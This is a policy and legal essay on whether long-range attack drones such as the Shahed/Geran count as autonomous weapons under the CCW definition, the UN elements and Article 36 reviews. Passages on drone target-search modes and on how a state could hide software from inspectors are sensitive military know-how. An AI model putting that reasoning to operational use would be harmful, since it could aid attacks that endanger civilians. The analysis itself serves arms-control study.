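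CNAS (2021), a Washington research group, describes an older American missile designed to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over a group of enemy armoured vehicles. Each submunition could then search for a vehicle and attack it. Although nobody chose the individual vehicles, the missile would fall under the exclusion if the attackers had identified that particular formation.

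Several delegations wanted to close this gap by changing the word order. Bangladesh argued for "a group of specific targets", which would require a person to have determined each target, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate. Panama and Colombia supported the change. The wording the Chair explained before the adoption was still "specific group of targets".

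The difference could matter for a long-range drone. Suppose planners identify a column of 12 army lorries at eight in the evening and send a drone with recognition software to attack one of them. On the Chair's reading, the planners have determined a specific group, so the exclusion seems to apply. But the drone arrives five hours later, and at 40 kilometres per hour the column could be 200 kilometres away. The drone may find other lorries on the same road, and if its software can't tell them from the planners' column, it will in practice search for any army lorry, which is a category.

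Ireland raised this problem in the debate, warning that the longer a system operates and the further it travels, the less reliable the operator's assessment of the target becomes. Ireland and others supported a Brazilian proposal to tie the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack, but the Chair's recorded interpretation contains no such limit.

A practical test would be whether the drone could attack a lorry that was never in the column. If it could, the planners have given it a category of target, even if they meant only the column. This test goes a little further than the Chair did, but it fits the distinction between a group that people have determined and a category within which the system chooses.

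Even under Brazil's proposal, a basic Geran-2 would not have counted as an autonomous weapon system. The proposal would have narrowed an exclusion that matters only for weapons that can select targets, which a basic Geran-2 cannot do.

Paragraph 25 is a working definition and creates no treaty obligations. Türkiye stated for the record that it regards the paragraph as descriptive, but Russia, China and Britain each welcomed the report a week later, according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called the July draft of the paragraph "workable and principled" and warned against narrowing it.

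### The five arrangements under each definition

The table assumes that each drone can do only what its arrangement describes.

| Arrangement | US directive | ICRC | Paragraph 25 | UK, 2017 | China, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed target, fixed route | No: a person selected the target | No: no target profile triggers the strike | No: the drone can't identify or select a target | No: it follows a list of positions | No: it can't learn |
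| 2. Fixed target, changeable route | No: the drone chooses only its path | No: autonomy in navigation isn't enough | No: a new path is not a new target | No: avoiding a threat doesn't require understanding an aim | No: a new path is not learning |
| 3. Person changes or picks the target | No: semi-autonomous | No: a person intervenes to choose | No: the operator selects | No: the operator does the understanding | No: a person intervenes during the task |
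| 4. Person picks, drone follows | No: semi-autonomous | No: it locks on to a defined target | No: a person determined the specific target | No: it follows one object | No: a person intervenes during the task |
| 5. Drone picks by target profile | Yes: it selects after activation | Yes: a sensor match triggers the strike | Yes, unless people determined the specific group | No: matching a profile isn't understanding intent | No, unless it also has all the other features |

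The answer is the same for the first four arrangements under all five definitions, so the long dispute over definitions does not affect them, even though some of these drones carry advanced computers and fly for hours without a pilot.

The definitions differ only on arrangement 5. The Harpy, for example, searches for radars and attacks them without a person choosing which one. It doesn't understand a commander's intentions or teach itself new behaviour, so it would not count as autonomous under the British and Chinese definitions. Those definitions are therefore a poor guide to whether a person or the weapon chooses the targets.

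The results for arrangements 3 and 4 depend on a person really making the choice. Suppose software proposes an object and the operator has four seconds to press a button. If the drone can't attack until the operator presses it, the system still needs human intervention and probably falls outside paragraph 25, even if the operator always agrees. Some delegations feared this kind of rubber-stamping. None of these definitions measures how well the operator has considered the decision, so they can't replace the legal duty to verify a target.

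When the same drone is set to attack if the operator doesn't answer, it belongs in arrangement 5, because it can select and engage targets without the operator's approval.

### Hard cases

#### Are coordinates a target, or only a place?

In the earlier warehouse example, a planner chose coordinates because army lorries stood there, and the drone hit a yard where civilians were working. One could argue that the planner selected only a place, so no person selected the people and objects the drone struck.

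This view has some merit. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target concerns the actual person or object under attack. A planner who knows only the coordinates, and not what is there, hasn't properly verified the target.

But even if no human chose the target well, it doesn't follow that the drone chose it. Sari explains that selection, in its ordinary meaning, requires alternatives, criteria for telling them apart, and a decision to prefer one. A basic Geran-2 has a single set of coordinates and no alternatives. Sari concludes that missiles that fly to coordinates fixed in advance cannot select targets, and the same reasoning applies to the drone.

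The question is harder when the drone also carries recognition software, because the coordinates may then mark where it starts searching for a target. In the Zaporizhzhia case, investigators think that people chose a petrol station and that the Molniya's software was meant to pick a propane tank there. If the planners had studied the station and determined that its three tanks were the targets, those tanks might count as a specific group in the Chair's sense. If they gave the drone only the station's position and a general profile of propane tanks, they determined a category, and the software would choose a target within it.

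The published evidence fits the second description better, because the recognition code reportedly listed kinds of object. If so, paragraph 25 would cover the drone. But the two descriptions are hard to tell apart when the search area is small. A planner who sends a drone to a petrol station with one tank has in effect chosen that tank, even if the software contains only a general profile. If there are ten tanks, or the search continues down the street, the software selects the target.

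#### Does following an object count as selecting it?

A drone that follows a lorry has to identify the lorry again in every new image, so in a loose sense the drone continually selects one object over everything around it.

Under these definitions, following an already selected target does not make a weapon autonomous. The ICRC excludes locking on to a defined target, and the US category of semi-autonomous weapons covers those that engage only targets an operator has selected. In a background paper that Sari quotes, the UN group's Chair distinguished between matching an object to a general profile and "simply recognizing the intended specific target". Only matching to a general profile leaves open which object the weapon will attack.

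That distinction can break down if the drone loses sight of its target. Suppose the lorry goes under a bridge and two similar lorries come out. The tracker may follow the wrong one, as a person might. This is a tracking error if the software is still searching for the original lorry. But if it is programmed to attack any similar lorry when the original disappears, the drone is applying a target profile instead of following the lorry a person chose, and has moved from arrangement 4 to arrangement 5.

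The timing of target lock also matters, since some missiles lock on only after launch, when the target comes into the seeker's view. According to Sari, the American position is that the operator normally fires such a missile where it can be expected to find the intended target. That is reasonable if one ship is in a small patch of sea. If the missile may search a larger area and lock on to any ship of the right type, Sari considers it closer to the Harpy. The same test would apply to a Geran that locks on by itself after flying for five hours.

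#### What if a drone can choose but flies to fixed coordinates?

A Geran could have recognition software that lets it attack vehicles without human approval, but its crew could leave the software off and send it to strike a transformer.

The drone's classification under the American definition is unclear. The drone can select targets, which fits the wording for autonomous weapons, but in this attack people intend it to engage only the transformer they selected, which fits the wording for semi-autonomous weapons. The American definition emphasises how people use the machine, which favours the semi-autonomous category.

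The ICRC's definition includes weapons that have "modes" in which they select and engage targets on their own. The natural reading is that the drone has such a mode but is not currently using it.

On the Chair's reading of paragraph 25, whether a drone is an autonomous weapon depends on its capabilities, including those it doesn't use in a given attack. The exclusion, however, depends on what the people behind a particular attack have determined. Here they have chosen one transformer, so the exclusion appears to apply. The same drone could then be an autonomous weapon in one attack and not in another.

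Lundgren and Wood object to that kind of result, although they were criticising a different definition, which depends on the purpose of a deployment. They pointed out that an armed autonomous drone would stop being an autonomous weapon under that definition whenever its user sent it only to take pictures. They argue that a weapon's basic classification should not change with each mission.

It makes sense to classify the drone and each strike separately. Because the drone can select targets, those who build, test and buy it should treat it as an autonomous weapon. But when it carries out a preprogrammed attack, such as a strike on a transformer, nobody should blame the software for the choice of target. New Zealand similarly asked in the debate that the exclusion be understood narrowly and not free such systems or uses from relevant safeguards.

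A capability test should count only what a drone can do with the software it carries, including functions that a crew can switch on. If it also counted programs that someone might install later, it would cover many ordinary camera drones, because almost any drone with a camera and a good computer could select targets with the right program. Under the narrower test, a Geran with only a navigation program would not count, even if its computer could run a program that selects targets.

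The opposite problem arises when a drone's camera fails on the way and the drone can no longer select targets. Lundgren and Wood include the words "if properly functioning" in their definition so that an autonomous weapon with a fault still counts as one.

Under a capability test, investigators could show that a wrecked drone was an autonomous weapon by finding software that can select and attack targets without approval. They would also need a record of the flight to show that the drone selected the object it hit. Calling the Zaporizhzhia Molniya an autonomous weapon therefore takes less evidence than proving that its software chose a tank.

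#### What if it chooses only after losing its link?

Another drone has an operator who picks its targets by video. If jamming breaks the connection, the drone's software searches for a vehicle and attacks it. Otherwise, the drone behaves exactly as in arrangement 3.

The drone is still an autonomous weapon under the American directive because, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention. The ICRC's definition covers it because it has an autonomous mode. The drone also meets the capability test in paragraph 25, unless its search is limited to a specific target or group that people have already determined. China's 2018 definition would exclude it because a person controls part of the task.

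The Chair expressly rejected a test based on a weapon's primary function, which weakens any argument by a manufacturer that the autonomous mode is only a backup. The backup may also run often, since a drone can lose its link as it descends to attack even if nobody jams it. The software might then regularly choose the target that the drone hits, even if an operator chooses the targets during most of the flight.

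The result would be different if the drone used its lost-link mode only to fly to stored coordinates or to keep following an object that the operator had picked, because neither requires the drone to choose a new target. The result depends on what the drone does after it loses contact, which a description such as "operates autonomously when jammed" doesn't specify.

### Is the Shahed-136 a sign of growing autonomy, or a guided missile?

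In 2022, when Russia began using the Shahed-136 in Ukraine, the international campaign Stop Killer Robots treated the drone as a sign that weapons were becoming more autonomous. Other analysts describe it as a guided missile. OSMP classifies it as one, and Bode and Watts use a similar label, "direct attack munition".

Given the facts of 2022, the second group was right. The Shahed flew to stored coordinates and could not choose another target. Tomahawks from the 1980s had more sophisticated guidance. The Shahed was not evidence of a new kind of autonomy in weapons, since much Cold War equipment had at least as much.

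The campaign had better grounds for concern about how these drones would develop. A cheap aircraft that can fly 1,000 kilometres or more is a convenient platform for new sensors and software, and Russia has since added cameras, radios and better computers. In 2026 it used a Molniya drone that could probably choose a target. Stop Killer Robots (2025) urged states to keep the definition broad so that it would cover the dangers of increasing autonomy.

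But the Shahed itself hasn't become steadily more autonomous. The best-documented change came in 2025, when operators could steer some of the drones by video, which gave people more control over the target than they had in 2022. The Susanin module has made navigation less dependent on satellites, but people still choose the destination. The campaign's warning has held up fairly well as a forecast about cheap drones in general, but the Shahed of 2022 is not proof of it.

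"Guided missile" is the better label for the basic model, but it doesn't determine whether a weapon is autonomous. A cruise missile sent to a bridge doesn't select its target, whereas each of the six submunitions in the American missile selected its own vehicle. The Harpy, which explodes on its target much like a missile, selects radars. Calling a new Geran a missile describes its airframe and doesn't rule out its being an autonomous weapon.

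Some of the confusion arises because a basic Geran-2 is a weapon and flies autonomously, so "autonomous weapon" seems a fair description in ordinary English. Lundgren and Wood avoid this by separately defining "autonomous systems" as machines that, once activated, can carry out processes towards a person's goal without human input at the time. A basic Geran-2 arguably qualifies because of its autopilot. To be an autonomous *weapon system* in their sense, a machine must also identify, select and engage targets without such input, which the basic Geran-2 can't do.

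### Are the usual definitions too broad?

Lundgren and Wood think that a definition based only on selecting and engaging targets covers too much. It includes landmines, radar-homing missiles of a kind used for decades, and systems that shoot down incoming missiles. They argue that, read literally, it could even include trained attack dogs, or the bats that American researchers tried to fit with incendiary devices in the Second World War. A chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda might also be said to select and engage targets.

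They make a similar complaint about paragraph 25. A weapon built only to destroy equipment can still kill people, for example when wreckage falls on a town, so the reference to loss of life excludes very little.

Their examples of a propaganda chatbot and a dog are less convincing than the landmines. The definitions concern weapon systems, and the ICRC specifies that "engage" means to apply force, which a chatbot doesn't do. Drafts of paragraph 25 referred to weapons combined with "technological components", which doesn't describe a dog well.

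Landmines are a better test, and legal writers disagree about them. The ICRC accepts that mines are unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Sari thinks a typical mine selects nothing, because it reacts to whatever sets it off without comparing alternatives. A pressure mine explodes under an army lorry or a school bus of the same weight. Whether this is called a very crude target profile or no selection at all, no person chose the vehicle.

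If mines do count, that isn't necessarily a flaw in the definition. Many critics worry that the user of a drone with recognition software doesn't know exactly what it will hit, and the same is true of a mine. States can still regulate the two separately. They already have a CCW protocol on mines, and the December draft of the definition left room to exclude certain types of system later.

Both sides of the argument sometimes overlook a difference in how old homing missiles were used. Sari points out that an anti-radar missile fired at one particular radar doesn't select its target, even though it steers itself there. It does select its target if its user lets it search for any radar of a certain type. This distinction doesn't depend on the missile's age, so a broad definition is right to count a 1980s missile that searched for its own target as an autonomous weapon.

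Lundgren and Wood's proposal is more useful than their complaint. They suggest starting with a broad definition and adding details for a particular purpose, such as which functions are autonomous, whether the weapon is for use against people or objects, whether it can move, and whether it works in a swarm. For the functions, they recommend a military list of six steps, from finding a target to assessing the attack. Applying this list to long-range drones gives the following result.

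| Step | Arrangements 1 and 2 | Arrangement 3 | Arrangement 4 | Arrangement 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a possible target | People | People | People | Drone |
| Fix its position | People | People | People | Drone |
| Track it | Nobody, because the target's position is fixed | People, if the target moves | Drone | Drone |
| Choose it for attack | People | People | People | Drone, within limits set by people |
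| Engage it | Drone | Drone, perhaps with a person steering | Drone | Drone |
| Assess the result | People | People | People | People |

Specifying which functions are autonomous would have prevented several misleading headlines. A Geran that follows a locomotive picked by its operator is "autonomous in navigation and tracking, with the target chosen by a person." The term "autonomous drone" could describe either that Geran or the Zaporizhzhia Molniya. The added detail also helps engineers, because errors in tracking and errors in choosing a target need different tests.

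Tailored definitions are riskier in a treaty because each added condition gives a government a way to exclude its own weapons. A government could support rules for autonomous drones "designed to attack people" and then describe a drone that seeks out lorries as a weapon against objects, even though lorries have drivers. Lundgren and Wood want states to be open about the political aims behind a definition, but governments have little reason to disclose them. Britain's 2017 wording is an example of a definition written for a government's own convenience.

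They propose keeping the base definition broad for fundamental rules and using narrower definitions where a subject needs them. That works if the narrower definitions only add rules for particular weapons and can't exempt a weapon from the fundamental rules. A drone that searches for lorries to attack would then remain an autonomous weapon system however its owner described it, and the description would affect only which additional rules applied.

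## What rules would apply to an autonomous version, and could compliance be checked?

A long-range drone that picked its own targets would come under the same law of war as one that flies to stored coordinates. Its users could not lawfully aim it at civilians and would have to take the precautions in Article 57. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon, including an autonomous one, that cannot comply with this law.

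Classifying a drone as autonomous therefore removes none of its users' duties. In the United States, the classification can mean that senior officials have to approve the weapon. At the UN, it brings the drone under a set of "elements" that the expert group adopted with its definition in September 2026. The elements concern how states should design, test and use autonomous weapons, but they aren't a treaty. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that "must" in the text reflects only duties a state already has.

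### What the UN elements require

According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that the agreed elements include a requirement for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS spells out many of these measures, although negotiators kept changing the wording until the last evening.

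The draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its users can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. Delegations disagreed about how well users must be able to predict those effects. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation argued that the legal test is what people could expect beforehand, and that perfect prediction isn't required. On that view, a planner need not know which vehicle a drone will hit, but must have good grounds for expecting a lawful result.

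Human judgment and control was the hardest element to agree on. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* (2026), by a former member of the US delegation, reports that most states wanted "meaningful human control" at all times. The United States and others objected that the phrase means different things to different states. The mid-2026 draft called for "human judgment and control" but added that this doesn't imply constant direct control, so a drone without a radio link could still comply.

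The December draft suggests limiting the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. It also says the weapon must not be able to change its mission significantly without a person, for example by learning during flight. In September the chair chose the word "material" for such changes because he found terms like "substantially" too ambiguous. Türkiye understands the rule to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person authorised beforehand. A drone that flies around an air defence site on its way to the same target would not break the rule.

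States should also test these weapons in realistic conditions. Under the July 2026 draft, their targeting functions should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC. Some delegations didn't accept these as legal terms, so the chair added explanations. He also changed a requirement that people understand a weapon's effects into one that the effects *can* be understood, because understanding is difficult to guarantee.

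### What negotiators dropped

The December draft would have restricted autonomous weapons to military objects, but that restriction was gone by July. The ICRC wants it restored and limited to objects that are military *by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

Other objects become military only through their use, purpose or location, and they can become civilian again. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to ordinary service. Software that recognises the bus can't detect that its use has changed. A tank may also be a wrong target, for instance if its crew is surrendering, but it is very unlikely to have become a civilian vehicle since the planner last checked.

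The ICRC also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the July draft didn't contain.

A paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring autonomous weapons was deleted on 3 September, the day before the text was adopted. Under the December version, states were to refrain from transferring any that could not be used lawfully, except for training and developing countermeasures. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers. The deletion is a loss for the regulation of long-range drones, since Russia's first Shaheds came from Iran.

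A requirement of control and human judgment survived, so the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 went too far in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) when it described the result as the removal of the safeguards. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) gives a fairer assessment, that the report doesn't reflect all the progress the group had made but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

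### A drone that searches a railway

Suppose a drone with no radio link flies 600 kilometres to a 20-kilometre stretch of railway and searches it for up to an hour. It attacks the first locomotive it recognises, and if it finds none, it destroys itself over an empty field. The table applies the elements to this drone, using the December wording where it is the most detailed.

| Element | Could the drone meet it? |
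|---|---|
| Limits on area, duration and number of attacks | Yes: 20 kilometres, one hour and one attack |
| Limit on types of target | Formally yes, since "locomotive" is a type, though not a military one |
| No material change to the mission without a person | Yes, if it can't learn in flight, leave the stretch or switch to lorries |
| A way to deactivate or destroy itself | Yes: nobody can switch it off by radio, but the draft also accepts a self-destruct mechanism |
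| Testing | Partly: tests can show how well it recognises locomotives, but not who is using one |
| Human judgment and control | Disputed: a person sets the mission, but nobody assesses the train |
| Effects that users can anticipate and limit | Depends on the traffic |
| Only objects that are military by nature (dropped) | No |

The drone meets several of these elements without becoming much safer. A one-way drone can attack only once, but its owner can send 50 to the same area.

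The time limit also helps less than it seems to. Suppose four trains an hour use the line at 60 kilometres per hour, and one in four is working for the army. Each train takes 20 minutes to cross the stretch, so an average of 1.3 trains are on it at any moment. During an hour-long search, about 5.3 trains will be on the stretch at some point, 4 of them civilian. A drone that makes a single pass at 180 kilometres per hour needs less than 7 minutes, which cuts the total to about 1.8 trains, 1.3 of them civilian.

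The shorter search exposes fewer civilian trains, but three quarters of the trains are still civilian. If the drone attacks the first locomotive it meets, it will probably hit a civilian one even if its software never mistakes anything else for a locomotive. The planner can foresee that result, so should not launch the drone.

The same drone and software might comply on a branch line that carries only military trains. They might also comply on a mixed line if the planner had good evidence that a fuel train for the army would be the only traffic during the search. But the drone takes 3 hours and 20 minutes to reach the line, and a delayed passenger train could be there when the drone arrives, so the planner would need evidence about delays as well as the timetable.

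The ICRC's restriction would rule out using the drone on any of these lines, because an ordinary locomotive isn't military by nature. This would protect passengers if a planner misjudged the traffic. It would also forbid some autonomous attacks that could be lawful, such as the one on the branch line. An attacker could still hit those trains with a drone whose operator picks the target, so the restriction would hinder attackers most where jamming or distance makes a link to the operator impossible.

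### Does a software update need a new legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 binds both Russia and Ukraine. A state's own lawyers normally carry out the review, and the state doesn't have to publish the result.

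Reviewers of a basic Geran-2 would ask whether the drone can reach stored coordinates accurately enough, and could leave the choice of target to the planners. If an update lets software choose the target, the main question becomes whether the software can tell lawful targets from other objects in the places where the army plans to use it. The old review did not cover that question, so the update should trigger a new one, even if the airframe and computer stay the same.

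The December draft leads to the same result indirectly. Its paragraph on modifications covers significant changes to the targeting functions of existing autonomous weapons, so it wouldn't apply to a basic Geran-2, which isn't an autonomous weapon. But the update would turn the drone into one, so the army would be adopting a new autonomous weapon, and the draft says states should review those.

Later updates are harder to judge. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant" from the draft because the word could let states skip too many reviews. The campaign also objected that the draft only recommends reviews, although Article 36 already requires them. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) also raises the concern that developers update AI systems continuously.

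If the developers issued an update every week, fully reviewing each one would overwhelm the lawyers. A workable compromise would be to run every version through the same tests and send it back to the lawyers only if it can attack new kinds of object or makes noticeably more mistakes. A correction to the navigation program usually wouldn't need another legal review, but adding lorries to the target profile or greatly lowering the threshold for accepting a match would.

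Reviewers should also examine every mode a crew can switch on, because changing a setting can remove the need for an operator's approval even without an update.

An Article 36 review may have to cover more than the drone. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari points out that the UN definition covers any combination of components "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target. Read literally, this could include a sensor elsewhere in a network that might supply data for an attack, so the sensor might need review too. Sari doubts that the negotiators clearly intended this. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* makes a similar argument from a military perspective, that targeting software should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. That makes sense for software that picks targets for a whole fleet of drones, since one error could affect them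 all.

### The extra American approval

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires top Pentagon officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces receive them. The Congressional Research Service notes that this senior review is in addition to the ordinary weapons review and can be waived by the deputy secretary in cases of urgent military need.

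Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the extra approval, such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. A LUCAS that can attack only a target chosen by a person would normally count as semi-autonomous and would not need the approval either. Adding software that searched for launchers and attacked them would require it.

Commanders and operators must use appropriate care and follow the law of war with both the preprogrammed and the autonomous version, as Garamone (2023) explains in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*.

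The rules may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, issued on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Public reporting doesn't establish whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

### What states agreed in November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They left open whether it would be legally binding. The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said the 128 parties would start drafting an instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

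Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules, and nearly 100 states supported such negotiations. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements, and a year later more than 70 accepted them as a basis, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But the CCW decides by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that all the others support.

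*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to both Russia and the United States. The two countries' stated positions overlap but aren't identical.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It wants each state to decide how to keep human control. It also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

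The US directive requires "appropriate" levels of human judgment over the use of force, which leaves more room for interpretation than "meaningful human control" would.

Ukraine has supported UN resolutions that emphasise the human role in the use of force, according to Small Wars Journal. The tests in Crimea that Ukraine's former defence minister described are hard to reconcile with that position.

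Türkiye opposes using the group's work as a basis for a treaty, while China has called for a mandate that every party can accept.

States that consider existing law sufficient have a reasonable point about the railway drone, because the law already forbids an attack that a planner expects to hit a civilian train. New rules could also delay software that might distinguish civilians from military targets better than a tired operator.

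But existing law sets no maximum search area or time and doesn't list the objects that software may attack, so each state decides these things for itself. Austria warned that differing national interpretations could undermine the law, and the railway example supports that concern. One army's lawyers might approve a one-hour search based on a timetable, while another's might require live reports from the line. A treaty could settle such differences in advance.

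Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, for instance through the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Just Security warns that this could leave states inside and outside the new agreement following different rules, and complicate operations within NATO. The treaty could still influence the armies of states that did not join, but it would do little about Russian drones if Russia ignored it.

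### Why compliance is hard to check

Arms inspectors can count missiles and launchers, but counting drones doesn't show what their software does. Suppose inspectors examine 50 Gerans in a warehouse and find only navigation programs. That night, a technician could load a program that searches for locomotives, and the drones would look the same.

Inspecting wreckage avoids this problem because the drone flew with the software being inspected. Russia left the recognition code found in Zaporizhzhia unencrypted, but another army could hide its target profiles. Even readable code shows only what the drone could do, unless the flight log also survives.

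Small Wars Journal warns that this makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. A commander could also deliberately choose a civilian target and blame the software, and without a log that claim would be hard to disprove.

#### Would better records help?

A traceable drone of the kind the July draft envisaged would record what it sensed and why it attacked. Either the recorder would have to survive the explosion of a warhead of up to 90 kilograms, or the drone would have to transmit the record before impact. Transmitting it would require a radio link, which such a drone is usually meant to operate without.

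Safety measures can also destroy evidence. A drone that blows itself up after an unsuccessful search is less likely to injure someone who finds it, but the explosion also destroys its record. A mechanism that disables the warhead and leaves the computer intact would preserve the record for investigators, but the enemy could also study the computer.

Records kept at the launch site are more practical because the strike would not destroy them. For every flight, the army could store the software version, target profile, search area, time limit and name of the approving officer. A military prosecutor could then see whether the software exceeded its limits or the officer set bad ones.

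Compliance is hard to check because the attacker keeps the records. The December draft calls for internal investigations of possible violations, which can work in an army that wants to find its own mistakes. They offer little protection if the state ordered the violation. Outside investigators may get no access, as the UN Commission of Inquiry found when it asked Russia for information.

Türkiye insisted that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. A state could still deposit a digital fingerprint of each approved program with an outside body. The fingerprint, a short code computed from the software, changes if anyone alters the program but doesn't reveal how the program works. Investigators who recovered readable software could then check whether it matched an approved version. This would expose unapproved changes, but only if the state took part and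 enough of the drone's memory survived.

Small Wars Journal recommends international standards for testing and accountability rather than a total ban, which adversaries might ignore or circumvent. Common tests would help allies trust each other's drones. They would be much less useful for checking an enemy's drones, because a test that one program passed doesn't show which program the enemy loaded before an attack.

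Besides protecting civilians, the ICRC's restriction would make compliance easier to check. If states could use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, a wrecked drone whose software was set to search for locomotives or propane tanks would be strong evidence of a violation. Without that restriction, investigators also need to know what the planners had learned about the place and its traffic, and the attacker holds most of that information.
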